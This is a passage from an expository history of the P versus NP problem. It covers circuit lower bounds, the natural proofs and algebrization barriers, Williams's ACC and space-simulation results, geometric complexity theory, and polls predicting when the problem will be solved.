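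Razborov's own work showed that NOT gates can greatly reduce circuit size even when the function is monotone. Proving the opposite had seemed to be the only step left to P ≠ NP. He proved the same n^(c log n) bound for matching, the pairing problem that Edmonds had shown to be in P, so matching has polynomial-size circuits with NOT gates but none without them. In August 2026 Rao proved that monotone circuits need exponentially many gates, with √n in the exponent, to detect perfect matchings between two groups, so the savings from NOT gates can be exponential. A lower bound for monotone circuits therefore doesn't carry over to general circuits without some further fact about the function.

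### Approximation by polynomials

In 1987 Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved lower bounds for circuits that add counting gates to the ones Håstad had allowed. Smolensky showed, for example, that parity remains hard for constant-depth circuits even with gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by 3.

The first half of the proof shows that a small circuit of this kind agrees on most inputs with a low-degree polynomial modulo 3. A counting gate can be computed exactly by squaring the sum of its inputs, which gives 0 if the number of ones is divisible by 3 and 1 otherwise. An OR gate can be approximated by squaring the sum of a random subset of its inputs. The result is always 0 if every input is 0, and it is 1 with probability at least one half if any input is 1. Combining t such random choices reduces the error to at most 2^(−t) and gives a polynomial of degree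 2t. Each layer multiplies the degree by at most 2t, so for a fixed depth and polynomial size the final degree D is only a power of log n.

The second half shows that no polynomial of such low degree can agree with parity on most inputs. We now write −1 for true and 1 for false, which turns parity into the product x1x2...xn. Every variable squared is 1, so a long product of variables equals the parity product times the missing variables. With five variables, for example, x1x2x3x4 = (x1x2x3x4x5)x5. Suppose a polynomial of degree D agrees with parity on all but w inputs. If we substitute this polynomial for the parity product, every function on the inputs where the two agree becomes a polynomial of degree at most about n/2 + D.

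There are too few such polynomials. The number of three-valued functions on the good inputs is 3^(2^n − w). Since D is much smaller than √n, only slightly more than half of the 2^n products of variables have degree n/2 + D or less, so the number of polynomials is not much above 3^(2^n/2). Therefore w must be close to half of all inputs, which contradicts the first half of the proof.

The method works for gates that count modulo any prime or power of a prime. It doesn't work for gates that count modulo 6, because the argument needs a field, and no field has six elements. It also doesn't work for majority gates. *Top-Down Lower Bounds for Depth-Four Circuits*, by Göös, Riazanov and colleagues (2023), still lists random restrictions and polynomial approximation among the three main techniques for proving lower bounds on small-depth circuits.

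### Natural proofs

These results appeared within about six years, and it seemed reasonable to expect more of them for increasingly strong circuits. In *Natural Proofs* (1999 text; first presented in 1994 and published in a journal in 1997), Razborov and Rudich argued that the proofs shared a feature that would prevent this.

They describe a plan that many people had in mind for proving P ≠ NP. First define some measure of how irregular a function is. Then show by induction over the gates that small circuits compute only functions with low irregularity, and finally show that SAT has high irregularity. "High irregularity" is a property that some functions have and others lack. Razborov and Rudich call a property of this sort natural and useful against polynomial-size circuits if it meets three conditions:

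- **Constructivity.** Given the full table of a function's 2^n outputs, an algorithm can decide in time polynomial in 2^n whether the function has the property.
- **Largeness.** At least a 2^(−cn) share of all functions of n bits have the property, for some constant c. A random function therefore has it with a probability that is not negligible compared with the size of the table.
- **Usefulness.** No family of functions with the property has polynomial-size circuits.

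The first two conditions need to hold only for some narrower version of the property the proof uses. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes a natural property more simply as an efficient test that rejects every function of low complexity and accepts many random ones.

The proof for parity fits this definition, with constant-depth circuits in place of polynomial-size ones. The property it uses is that no restriction with a certain number of free variables makes the function constant. A random function almost always has this property. We can check it by going through all the restrictions. There are 3^n of them, because each variable is 0, 1 or free, and 3^n is less than the 1.6th power of the table's length.

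Smolensky's proof was harder to show to be natural. The obvious property to use is that no low-degree polynomial approximates the function, but nobody knew how to check that efficiently. Razborov and Rudich found another property in the proof that can be checked by computing the rank of a matrix. They argued that all known proofs of lower bounds for circuits with NOT gates were natural or could be made natural by similar changes.

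They could also explain why largeness is hard to avoid. Suppose a measure of complexity assigns at most 1 to a single variable or its negation, and assigns to an AND or OR of two functions at most the sum of their values. If one function f has the value t, then at least a quarter of all functions have a value of t/4 or more. To see why, choose a random function g and write f as

(g and (not g xor f)) or (not g and (g xor f))

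The first half equals f when g is 1, and the second half equals f when g is 0. Each of the four functions g, not g, (not g xor f) and (g xor f) is uniformly random on its own. If more than three quarters of all functions had values below t/4, some choice of g would make all four values smaller than t/4. Their sum would then be less than t, and so would the value of f. Therefore, if a measure of this kind is large for SAT, it must also be large for a great many other functions.

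For constructivity they had no such theorem, only the observation that nearly all properties in combinatorics satisfy it.

### How a natural proof would break a cipher

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient procedure that turns a random seed of k bits into 2k bits that no efficient test can tell apart from truly random ones. A natural proof that SAT needs superpolynomial circuits would supply such a test for every generator:

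1. Take any generator G that has polynomial-size circuits, and let n = k^ε for some small ε > 0. With k = 10,000 and ε = 1/4, for example, n is 10.
2. Build a binary tree with n levels of branching. Put the seed at the root and apply G to it. Pass the first half of the output to the left and the second half to the right, and do the same at every later node.
3. Define a function of n bits by letting the input choose left or right at each level. The function's value is the first bit at the leaf it reaches. Each seed yields one such function.
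4. To compute the function, only n applications of G are necessary. Since k is a fixed power of n, the function has circuits of size polynomial in n. By usefulness, it lacks the natural property once n is large enough.
5. By largeness, a truly random function has the property with probability at least 2^(−cn).
6. By constructivity, we can check the property from the function's table in time 2^(O(n)). This check therefore distinguishes the tree's functions from random ones, with a small but sufficient advantage.

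The last step turns this into a test for G itself. We replace the outputs of G in the tree with truly random strings, one node at a time. Fewer than 2^n replacements turn the pseudorandom function into a random one, so at least one replacement must account for a 2^(−n) share of the total advantage. At that node, the check can distinguish an output of G from 2k random bits. Its size is still 2^(O(n)), which is 2^(O(k^ε)). Since ε can be as small as we like, every generator is far weaker than cryptographers believe. In the example, the table has 1,024 entries, while an attacker who tried all seeds would have to go through 2^10,000.

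The theorem assumes that, for some constant δ > 0, there is a generator with polynomial-size circuits and k-bit seeds whose outputs no circuit of size less than 2^(k^δ) can tell from random strings with an advantage of at least 2^(−k^δ). Under this assumption, no natural proof can show that any function lacks polynomial-size circuits. A generator that resisted only polynomial-size circuits would not be enough, because the test that a natural proof provides is larger than polynomial size.

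Razborov and Rudich considered the assumption quite plausible. They cited the slowness of known factoring algorithms and a generator based on discrete logarithms that people believed to have hardness 2^(k^(1/3)). Current papers usually start from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) gives the standard derivation of strong pseudorandom functions from one-way functions with subexponential security. The assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, because if P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could recognize a generator's outputs by checking whether a matching seed exists. The assumption needs only some δ above zero, so whether the faster 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 make it less plausible is a separate question.

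The result also shows, without any unproven assumption, that no natural proof can establish that discrete logarithms require exponential-size circuits. If discrete logarithms do require circuits that large, they give a pseudorandom generator strong enough to defeat the natural property the proof would rely on, and if they don't, the claim is false and can't be proved.

### What the barrier leaves open

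The barrier applies to circuits much weaker than general ones. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1. If a few layers of these gates can compute strong pseudorandom functions, then natural proofs fail for those circuits too. *Natural proofs for quantum state preparation lower bounds* (2026) mentions four layers as a case where the barrier already applies. The successful methods of the 1980s therefore stopped at circuits only slightly weaker than those that seem able to support cryptography.

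The theorem excludes only proofs that meet all three conditions. Shannon's counting argument isn't natural, because nobody knows how to check efficiently whether a function needs a large circuit, and under the theorem's assumption no large subset of the functions that do can be easy to check either. The theorem doesn't cover Razborov's clique bound, because there is no workable notion of a random monotone function and so largeness has no clear meaning. Razborov and Rudich stated that their result has no bearing on the future of counting or diagonalization. A proof about circuits could also rely on a property that very few functions share. In *Who’s Afraid of Natural Proofs?* (2009), a post on his blog, Richard Lipton asks whether the obstacle should worry anyone and answers that he doesn't know.

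Razborov and Rudich's natural proofs barrier is of little use for forecasting. In 1987, someone could have extrapolated from the lower bounds for constant-depth circuits, first without and then with counting gates, and predicted a date for general circuits. The theorem gave good reason to distrust that prediction but didn't supply a better one. It is consistent both with a proof that needs only one clever property that SAT shares with few other functions, and with a proof that needs a theory that would take mathematicians a century to develop.

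The best known bounds don't measure how far away a proof is either. The coefficient in the linear lower bound for general circuits took three decades to pass 3 and then rose from 3.1 to 4 within about five years, but no trend in a coefficient predicts when a superlinear bound will appear. A bound can also stay unchanged because there is little room to improve it. Majority, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, looked harder than parity, and researchers took their failure to improve Håstad's bound for it as evidence that their techniques were weak. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (2026) then constructed constant-depth circuits that match the bound up to a constant in the exponent, so the old technique had already given nearly the best possible bound. The paper's discussion suggests that "we were actually further along than we thought", but also that, with majority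 settled, the next breakthrough in lower bounds seems less likely to come from simple functions, and more complicated ones may not lend themselves to such elegant theory.

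## 1990 to 2025: methods designed to avoid the barriers

By 1994 complexity theorists had two families of lower-bound proofs, each limited by a different barrier. Diagonalization relativizes but avoids the natural proofs barrier, while the circuit arguments of the 1980s are natural but don't relativize. The obvious plan was to combine the two, and the technique they needed had already come out of research on cryptography.

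### Arithmetization

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that the answer to a problem is "yes". The verifier has only polynomial time but can use random numbers. IP is the class of problems for which an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 2/3 whenever the answer is "yes", and no prover succeeds with probability above 1/3 when the answer is "no". NP is the special case in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier uses no randomness.

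Aaronson recounts that in the late 1980s most researchers felt that IP was only slightly larger than NP. An oracle constructed by Fortnow and Sipser supported this view, because with it some problem has no interactive proof even though its "no" answers have short certificates. Around 1990, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan nevertheless found an interactive proof that a formula is unsatisfiable, and Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem that a machine can solve in polynomial memory, which established the theorem IP = PSPACE.

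The proof replaces logic with arithmetic: "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. These expressions agree with the logical ones when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers. The unsatisfiable formula (x or y) and (not x) and (not y), for example, becomes

q(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y)

A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the values of its polynomial at all zero-one inputs add up to 0. With 100 variables there are 2^100 values, too many for the verifier to add, so the prover has to commit to partial sums, one variable at a time. All calculations are modulo a prime larger than the number of assignments, here 101:

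1. The prover sends a polynomial q1(x) and claims that it equals q(x, 0) + q(x, 1). An honest prover sends x(1 − x). The verifier checks that q1(0) + q1(1) = 0.
2. The verifier picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the value q1(5) = −20.
3. The prover sends a polynomial q2(y) and claims that it equals q(5, y). An honest prover sends −20 + 36y − 16y^2. The verifier checks that q2(0) + q2(1) = −20.
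4. No variables remain to sum over, so the verifier works out q(5, y) from the formula and compares.

If the formula is satisfiable, the true q1 fails the first check, so a cheating prover must send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the false one almost always has the wrong value at a random point. The prover must then defend another false claim with one fewer variable. If this happens in every round, the verifier catches the lie by the last step.

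The proof doesn't relativize because the verifier has to evaluate the formula at numbers other than 0 and 1, such as 5. An oracle answers questions only about strings of zeros and ones, so a formula that contains oracle queries has no value at those numbers.

Interactive proofs for PSPACE also led to new lower bounds. Suppose every problem in PSPACE had polynomial-size circuits. Computing the prover's replies is itself a PSPACE problem, so the prover could send a circuit for it in a single message, and the verifier could then hold the conversation with the circuit. Buhrman, Fortnow and Thierauf combined this argument with diagonalization to prove a lower bound for MA_EXP, the class of problems with exponentially long certificates that a randomized checker can verify in exponential time. If every problem in MA_EXP had polynomial-size circuits, a scaled-up version of the one-message argument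 would show that MA_EXP contains every problem solvable in exponential memory. But diagonalization produces a problem solvable in exponential memory that has no polynomial-size circuits. Some problem in MA_EXP therefore has no polynomial-size circuits, and the proof avoids both barriers.

### Algebrization

MA_EXP is a far larger class than NP, and researchers could not extend the method to much smaller classes. Aaronson and Wigderson (2008), in *Algebrization*, explained why. They gave machines a stronger oracle, which answers queries about bit strings and also evaluates a low-degree polynomial that extends those answers to other numbers. If the oracle computes OR on two bits, for instance, a machine can also ask for the value of x + y − xy at x = 5 and y = 7, which is −23. With such an oracle, the verifier can evaluate formulas that contain queries, so IP = PSPACE holds again, and so do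 the lower bounds derived from it.

P = NP also holds for some oracle of this kind. As in Baker, Gill and Solovay's 1975 proof, we can start with a problem that is complete for polynomial space. We then extend it to the polynomial in which no variable is squared. A machine can compute this extension in polynomial memory too, so the extension adds no power and the 1975 argument still works. A proof of P ≠ NP therefore needs some fact about computation that can fail even with these stronger oracles. Aaronson and Wigderson proved that a proof of P = NP needs such a fact too.

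They also found an algebraic oracle with which every problem in NEXP has polynomial-size circuits. NEXP is the version of NP that allows exponentially long certificates and checking time, without randomness. The barrier therefore starts almost exactly where the known lower bounds ended. The original definition was awkward because it gave some complexity classes the stronger oracle and others the ordinary one, but Aydınlıoğlu and Bach later found a uniform version.

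### Lower bounds from faster algorithms

A surprising algorithm can also lead to a lower bound. If there were a fast way to check every exponential-time computation using a short certificate, NP would contain problems known, by diagonalization, to be outside P, so P ≠ NP would follow. Nobody expects such an algorithm to exist, but weaker algorithms of this kind do exist.

One such argument shows that no algorithm using almost no memory can solve 3-SAT in n^c steps if c is less than √2, or about 1.41. Suppose that such an algorithm exists. We can cut a run of T steps into about √T segments and record a snapshot of memory at each cut. The run accepts exactly when there exist snapshots such that, for every segment, the machine gets from one snapshot to the next. This "there exist ... for every" statement takes only about √T steps to check. The supposed algorithm also lets us remove the "for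 every", but this raises the running time to the power c. Now take any problem with certificates that take n^2 steps to check. The supposed algorithm gives it an algorithm that takes n^(2c) steps, hence a "there exist ... for every" form that takes n^c steps, and hence certificates that take n^(c^2) steps to check. Since c^2 is less than 2, every such problem would have a faster checker, which contradicts the hierarchy theorem for certificate-based computation.

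Lipton and Viglas proved this bound, and Williams later raised the exponent to 2cos(π/7), about 1.801. In 2012 Buss and Williams showed that proofs of this pattern can't go higher. The bound also applies only to algorithms with very little memory. No one has ruled out an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in linear time using plenty of memory.

Ryan Williams had more success with circuits. In work he first presented in 2011, he proved that some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size ACC circuits. These circuits have constant depth and contain AND, OR and NOT gates, plus gates that count modulo any fixed number, including 6, which Smolensky's method cannot handle. For more than twenty years before his proof, almost nothing was known about them. Nobody could even rule out that polynomial-size, depth-three circuits made only of modulo-6 gates solve every problem that an exponential-time machine can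 solve when it gets answers to NP questions in a single step. Williams (2013) calls such questions "notorious and somewhat embarrassing" in *Non-Uniform ACC Circuit Lower Bounds*.

Suppose, on the contrary, that all of NEXP has such circuits, and take any problem with certificates that take 2^n steps to check.

1. A version of Cook's theorem turns an input of length n into a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2^n clauses. The formula is too long to write out, but a circuit of size about n^5 describes it by producing any clause from its number.
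2. Under the assumption, if this formula is satisfiable, some satisfying assignment also has a short description. This is a small circuit W that gives the value of any variable from the variable's number. W can take the place of the exponentially long certificate.
3. To check W, join the two circuits into one that takes a clause number and outputs 1 if the assignment violates that clause. W is correct exactly when no input makes the joint circuit output 1.
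4. That is a satisfiability question about a circuit with only slightly more than n inputs. Trying every input takes more than 2^n steps and gains nothing. But an algorithm that beats exhaustive search by a large enough fixed power of n finishes in fewer than 2^n steps.

Every problem of this kind would then have a checker noticeably faster than 2^n, which the hierarchy theorem forbids. (The circuit in step 1 may not be an ACC circuit, but under the assumption an equivalent ACC circuit exists, and the certificate can include it.)

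The speed-up can be tiny compared with the number of steps in exhaustive search. For n = 1,000, exhaustive search takes about 10^301 steps, and an algorithm that is faster by a factor of n^11 still takes about 10^268.

Williams then had to find such an algorithm for ACC circuits. With 100 inputs, for example, we can fix ten of them in all 1,024 possible ways and join the copies of the circuit with an OR gate. The new circuit has only 90 inputs and is satisfiable exactly when the old one is. Using a theorem from the 1990s, we can convert it into a two-layer circuit that applies a simple function to the number of AND gates in a long list that output 1. For such circuits, an algorithm can fill in the table of all 2^90 outputs with little work per entry. Having fewer inputs saves more time than the larger circuit adds, provided we fix few enough inputs.

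This algorithm is the only part of the proof that depends on special properties of ACC. Williams proved that for any reasonable class of circuits, a satisfiability algorithm with a similar small speed-up would give a lower bound for NEXP. So even for unrestricted circuits, the missing step is an algorithm slightly faster than exhaustive search, and algorithm designers have long experience looking for such algorithms.

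The theorem is only a weak step towards P ≠ NP, since NEXP is much larger than NP and ACC circuits are much weaker than general ones. Its proof does avoid the relativization and algebrization barriers. In *State of circuit lower bounds now slightly less humiliating*, Aaronson was less sure that the third barrier, natural proofs, applied to ACC circuits at all, because nobody had a good candidate for a pseudorandom function that they can compute. If such a function exists, the proof avoids that barrier too, because it uses diagonalization.

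Later work brought the problems in these theorems much closer to NP, but the circuits are still far from general. *Progress on the Frontier*, a 2018 post on Richard Lipton's blog, describes how Cody Murray and Williams replaced NEXP with problems whose solutions can be checked in only 2^((log n)^k) steps, for a fixed k. For n = 1,024 and k = 2, that is 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for exponential time. The original method also left open whether small circuits might still work for infinitely many input lengths. In *Almost-Everywhere Circuit Lower Bounds from Non-Trivial Derandomization*, Chen, Lyu and Williams extended it to bounds that hold for all but finitely many lengths.

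### Geometric complexity theory

Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni took a longer route, through Valiant's algebraic version of the question. The determinant of a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. The permanent is the same expression with every minus sign changed to a plus, here ad + bc. Determinants are easy to compute, but permanents appear to be extremely hard. The 2×2 permanent equals the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). Valiant conjectured that writing the n×n permanent as an m×m determinant in this way requires m to grow faster than any fixed power of n. Proving a strong enough version of this conjecture would separate VP from VNP.

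Geometric complexity theory turns the conjecture into a question about whether one shape lies inside another. The determinant's shape consists of all the polynomials that linear changes of variables can produce from the m×m determinant, together with their limits, and it sits in a space of very high dimension. The permanent's shape is formed in the same way, after multiplying the permanent by a power of an extra variable so that its degree matches the determinant's. If the permanent could be written as an m×m determinant, its shape would lie inside the determinant's.

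To show that the permanent's shape doesn't lie inside the determinant's, we look at the polynomial functions on each shape. The changes of variables act on these functions and split them into standard building blocks called irreducible representations, each of which occurs a certain number of times. If the permanent's shape lay inside the determinant's, every function on the smaller shape would come from one on the larger, so no block could occur more often for the permanent than for the determinant. A block that occurs more often for the permanent therefore proves that m is too small. Mulmuley and Sohoni call such a block a multiplicity obstruction.

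The plan has a good way to avoid the natural proofs barrier. The symmetries of the permanent determine it up to a constant factor, and the same is true of the determinant. One symmetry of the permanent is that swapping two rows leaves it unchanged. A random polynomial is almost never determined by its symmetries, so an argument that relies on this property doesn't apply to most functions.

The founders want an efficient algorithm for finding obstructions because they expect that designing one would teach them where to look. As an intermediate goal, Mulmuley proposed an algorithm that takes a number n and outputs a proof that 3-SAT instances of size n have no circuits below some superpolynomial size. Aaronson compares this to Fermat's Last Theorem, which number theorists had verified by computer for all exponents up to four million just before Wiles announced his proof. The known general methods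 for finding obstructions are much too slow, taking doubly or triply exponential time even with a limit on the degree. Mulmuley has written that nobody should expect fundamentally stronger lower bounds until researchers understand both efficient algorithms and the geometry deeply enough. There is no agreed way to tell how close they are to that understanding.

The simplest version of the plan, which relied on occurrence obstructions, has failed. These are blocks that occur for the permanent and not at all for the determinant. They would be easier to handle, because deciding whether a number is zero can be much easier than computing it. In *No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory* (2016), Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova proved that such obstructions cannot give a superpolynomial lower bound. Multiplicity obstructions remain possible. *On geometric complexity theory* (2019)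 describes a much smaller problem of the same kind where they succeed and occurrence obstructions provably don't, although part of the proof needed a large computer calculation. The paper also points out that in the ranges where occurrence obstructions are known to fail, any obstruction would give very strong new lower bounds, so multiplicity obstructions there are probably hard to find too.

Success with the permanent would still leave P versus NP open. Mulmuley and Sohoni have a version of their approach for P versus NP, but it uses finite fields, where mathematicians understand the necessary geometry even less well. The November 2026 lower bound for the permanent did not come from geometric complexity theory.

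### How hard is it to recognize hardness?

Meta-complexity is the study of computational problems about computational difficulty. The main example is the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP. Given the full table of a function's outputs and a number s, the task is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes the function. Yablonski claimed in 1959 that exhaustive search was unavoidable for essentially this problem. MCSP is in NP because the circuit is a certificate that we can check against the table row by row.

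A fast algorithm for MCSP would give a stronger test for hard functions than a natural proof does, so it would also break every pseudorandom generator. Nobody knows whether MCSP is NP-complete, and Aaronson cites work by Kabanets and Cai and by Murray and Williams that shows major obstacles to proving that it is with existing techniques.

MCSP formalizes one sense of "how hard is it to prove hardness?", but a forecaster needs a different one. MCSP takes an arbitrary table of finite size, while a proof of P ≠ NP concerns one problem at all input lengths. That proof might be short even if MCSP takes exponential time, because SAT has structure that most tables lack. In 2014 Brynmor Chapman and Williams suggested using one such feature. Any circuit for SAT can be made to output a satisfying assignment when there is one, so it is enough to rule out small circuits that do this. They showed that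 if SAT has no polynomial-size circuits, there is a proof of this that is "natural" in a modified sense, but they didn't show how to find it.

Research on MCSP also produced unusual evidence about how far away a proof of P ≠ NP might be. Igor Oliveira and Rahul Santhanam gave the name hardness magnification to theorems in which a modest-looking lower bound implies a very strong one. Aravind Srinivasan had proved an early example in 2003. P ≠ NP would follow from a proof that even very rough approximations to the size of the largest clique take at least n^(1+ε) steps, for some fixed ε > 0. If P equaled NP, some algorithm would find the largest clique in a network of m points in, say, m^3 steps. Given a network of a million points, we could run the algorithm on a random sample of 100, which takes a million steps, and use the result to estimate the answer for the whole network. A larger exponent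 would only mean a smaller sample and a rougher estimate. So if P = NP, a rough approximation takes barely more than linear time, which a lower bound of n^(1+ε) would rule out.

*Beyond Natural Proofs* (2019) considers randomized formulas for a version of MCSP. Formulas are circuits in which each gate feeds only one other gate, and these are allowed errors on one side only. Researchers have proved that such formulas need size at least N^(2−ε), where N is the length of the truth table. Raising this bound slightly, to N^(2+ε), would imply strong lower bounds for all circuits of logarithmic depth. Those lower bounds would go far beyond anything known, but they still would not prove P ≠ NP.

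The theorem could be read as a sign that the goal is close, but it is equally good evidence that improving the bound from just below N^2 to just above it is as hard as the famous problem this would solve. Nobody knows whether the proof of the weaker bound can be adapted to prove the stronger one. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) concludes only that strong lower bounds seem out of reach of current techniques, and that there is also "a lack of understanding of what this very statement means".

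### A result that experts thought impossible

In 1975 Hopcroft, Paul and Valiant showed that any computation of t steps can be redone with about t/log t memory, usually by taking much more time. For fifty years nobody found a substantially better method for general multitape Turing machines, a standard model of computation. Many researchers came to believe that no method could reduce the memory to t^(1−ε) for any fixed ε > 0, and Sipser and others assumed this in theorems about randomness.

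In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape machine can be done with a constant times √(t log t) memory cells. This disproved the view that some of these computations need close to t cells. The previous bound was a constant times t/log t. Ignoring constants, the new bound for a trillion steps is about 6 million cells, compared with about 25 billion under the old one.

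The proof cuts the run into blocks of b steps. The outcome of each block depends on a few earlier blocks, so the whole run becomes a tree with about t/b levels and about b bits at each node. The obvious way to evaluate the tree stores b bits at every level, or about t bits in total, which saves no memory. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found a way to reuse the same b bits of memory at every level, adding only about log b bits per level. Their method turns the function at each node into a low-degree polynomial, much as arithmetization does with a formula. The total memory is then about b + (t/b) log b, and choosing b to balance the two terms gives √(t log t).

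Stephen Cook and several colleagues had introduced this tree problem in the hope of proving it hard. They conjectured that it needs more than logarithmic memory, which would have separated P from a smaller class. Instead, the problem turned out to have an algorithm good enough for Williams to prove, by diagonalization, that some problems solvable in linear memory need almost n^2 steps on a multitape machine. Proving that P differs from PSPACE this way would require replacing n^2 with every fixed power of n, and proving P ≠ NP is harder still, because it implies P ≠ PSPACE. One possible approach is to repeat the trick inside each block, but that requires turning the blocks into polynomials using little memory, and nobody knows how to do that.

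He also thinks that if his reduction had come before the Cook–Mertz algorithm, the field, himself included, would probably have called it a "barrier". It would have shown that any much better algorithm for the tree problem would improve a fifty-year-old simulation, and people might have stopped looking for one. This is a reason to doubt that a result is out of reach just because it would imply something surprising. The experts here underestimated what an algorithm could do, and that kind of mistake would also matter if P equaled NP. The barriers to proving P ≠ NP are not weakened by this, because they are theorems about what certain methods cannot do.

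### Could the axioms leave the question open?

Since the 1970s some people have speculated that these methods keep stalling because the usual axioms of mathematics don't settle P versus NP. The barriers show that certain techniques are weak, but they aren't evidence against the foundations of mathematics, even though they seem to support this speculation. Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani wrote down axioms about computation that capture exactly the relativizing techniques, and P versus NP is provably independent of them. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova did the same for algebrization. Aaronson replies that complexity theorists have already proved results that these axioms cannot yield.

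Others point to the Continuum Hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms can neither prove nor refute. Forcing, a technique for building alternative universes of sets, gives half of that result. It cannot give a similar result for P versus NP, because the alternative universes have the same whole numbers and the same truths about them. For the same reason, any proof of P ≠ NP that used the Continuum Hypothesis could be redone without it.

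An independence proof might also leave open whether P equals NP, though for some other famous problems it would settle the question. If the axioms could not decide Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, the conjecture would have to be true, because a finite calculation could verify any counterexample. A counterexample to P ≠ NP would be a fast algorithm for SAT, and no finite number of test runs can confirm that an algorithm is correct and fast on every formula.

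In a 2017 mailing-list post, *Aaronson's Summary of Incompleteness*, the logician Harvey Friedman noted that nobody can show that P versus NP is independent even of elementary function arithmetic, a system far weaker than the usual axioms for whole numbers. The lack of an independence result doesn't make a proof from the usual axioms any more likely, since nobody has found a proof in the weak system either. But people who think the question is undecidable have yet to show it even in this much easier case. A forecaster has to leave some probability that the question will never be settled, and so far can only use personal judgement to decide how much.

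## 2000 to mid-2026: attempts to predict when it would be solved

The barriers helped to explain why Sipser lost his bet of an ounce of gold, but nobody could use them to predict when the problem would be solved. After 2000, people tried to predict this by asking theorists for their guesses and by counting how many years other conjectures had stayed open.

### Three polls

Gasarch ran three polls on P versus NP for SIGACT News, a newsletter for theoretical computer scientists. For the first, which appeared in 2002, he posted his questions to theory newsgroups and emailed theorists whose addresses he had, and 100 people answered. Ten years later he used email and his blog and got 152 answers, which he reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (Gasarch, 2012). For the third, reported in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (Gasarch, 2019), 124 people filled in an online form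 in 2018.

None of these was a random sample. Anyone who read the newsgroups or the blog could answer, and in 2018 only 61 of the 94 people who reported their highest degree had a doctorate.

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
| P ≠ NP | 61 | 126 | 109 |
| P = NP | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Other answer or no opinion | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Answer expected before 2100 | 62 | 81 | 84 |
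| Later or never | 17 | 63 | 40 |
| No date given | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Median date | 2030s | 2060s to 2080s | 2050s |

In the medians, answers of "never" and "a long time" count as later than any date. The medians are approximate because the published counts for each decade in the 2012 and 2019 polls don't quite add up to the totals.

Gasarch reports that 62% of all respondents in 2002, 53% in 2012 and 66% in 2019 expected an answer before 2100, which makes the 2019 group the most optimistic. But he counts people who gave no date, 21 in 2002 and eight in 2012, as if they had disagreed. Without them, the shares are 78%, 56% and 68%, so optimism fell sharply and then partly recovered.

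The recovery amazed Gasarch, who knew of little or no progress since 2012. It may reflect a change in who answered rather than a change of mind, since the online form drew answers from many people who would not have volunteered an opinion by email. Gasarch also asked whether P = BPP, that is, whether every problem that a randomized algorithm can solve quickly also has a fast algorithm without randomness. All 13 people who commented on this in 2012 thought so, but only 61 of 94 did in 2019. Among those Gasarch judged to have thought seriously about P versus NP, the 2019 figure was 98%. These experts were also about as optimistic about a solution as the whole group of 2012, with 55% expecting one before 2100, compared with 69% of the other respondents in 2019.

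Some answers were jokes. *Third Poll on P vs NP and related Questions is out now!* (Gasarch, 2019) reports that five people said Harambe, a gorilla who had died in 2016, would solve the problem, more than named any other individual.

In 2019, 99% of the experts polled chose P ≠ NP, but not all of them were necessarily 99% sure. Ryan Williams, who proved the ACC lower bound, gave P ≠ NP only an 80% chance in an essay published the same year. Lane Hemaspaandra, who edits the column, pointed out in 2012 that most theorists had once been wrong about several other pairs of complexity classes, including IP and PSPACE.

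Gasarch tested whether people were more confident that P ≠ NP or that a proof is far off. He asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine hearing from three experts they trusted that someone had settled the question, but not which way, and to say which answer they would then expect. Suppose someone is 99% sure that P ≠ NP, but also thinks that a fast algorithm, if there is one, is 99 times as likely to have been found by now as a proof that there is none. The two ratios cancel, so the news should lower their confidence to 50%. Of the 89 people who answered, 72 stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched. In *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (2019), Gasarch says he would have switched, because he is more confident that a proof is far off than that P ≠ NP. The test was flawed, since several people stayed with P ≠ NP because the three experts he named all believe it.

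A single date doesn't show how uncertain the person who gave it was. If a hundred theorists all thought that the answer might come at any time in the next 500 years, and each reported the midpoint, the poll would show perfect agreement even though none of them believed in that date. Several respondents tried to convey their uncertainty. Eric Allender wrote in 2012 that P ≠ NP would be proved within 25 years and that his estimate was "completely meaningless, of course". Aaronson was unsure even of the logarithm of the number of years, meaning that he couldn't choose between decades, centuries and millennia. He agreed with the physicist David Deutsch that nobody can give probabilities for an event that depends on knowledge that doesn't exist yet.

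Predicted dates also tended to move later as time passed. David Barrington predicted 2030 in the first poll and 2040 in the second, but Clyde Kruskal stayed with 2036 so that he could "be wrong only once". Seventeen people in the first poll named a year before 2020, and all of them were wrong. Fortnow wrote in 2018 that he would always say 50 years, since solutions arrive like events in a Poisson process. In such a process, the chance of an event in the next year doesn't depend on how long people have waited, so he could consistently give the same estimate every decade.

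In 2002, Stephen Fenner said he would bet $5,000 that the problem would remain unsolved for five years, $1,000 for ten years, $500 for twenty and $200 for forty. He would have won the first three bets, since the problem was still unsolved in 2022.

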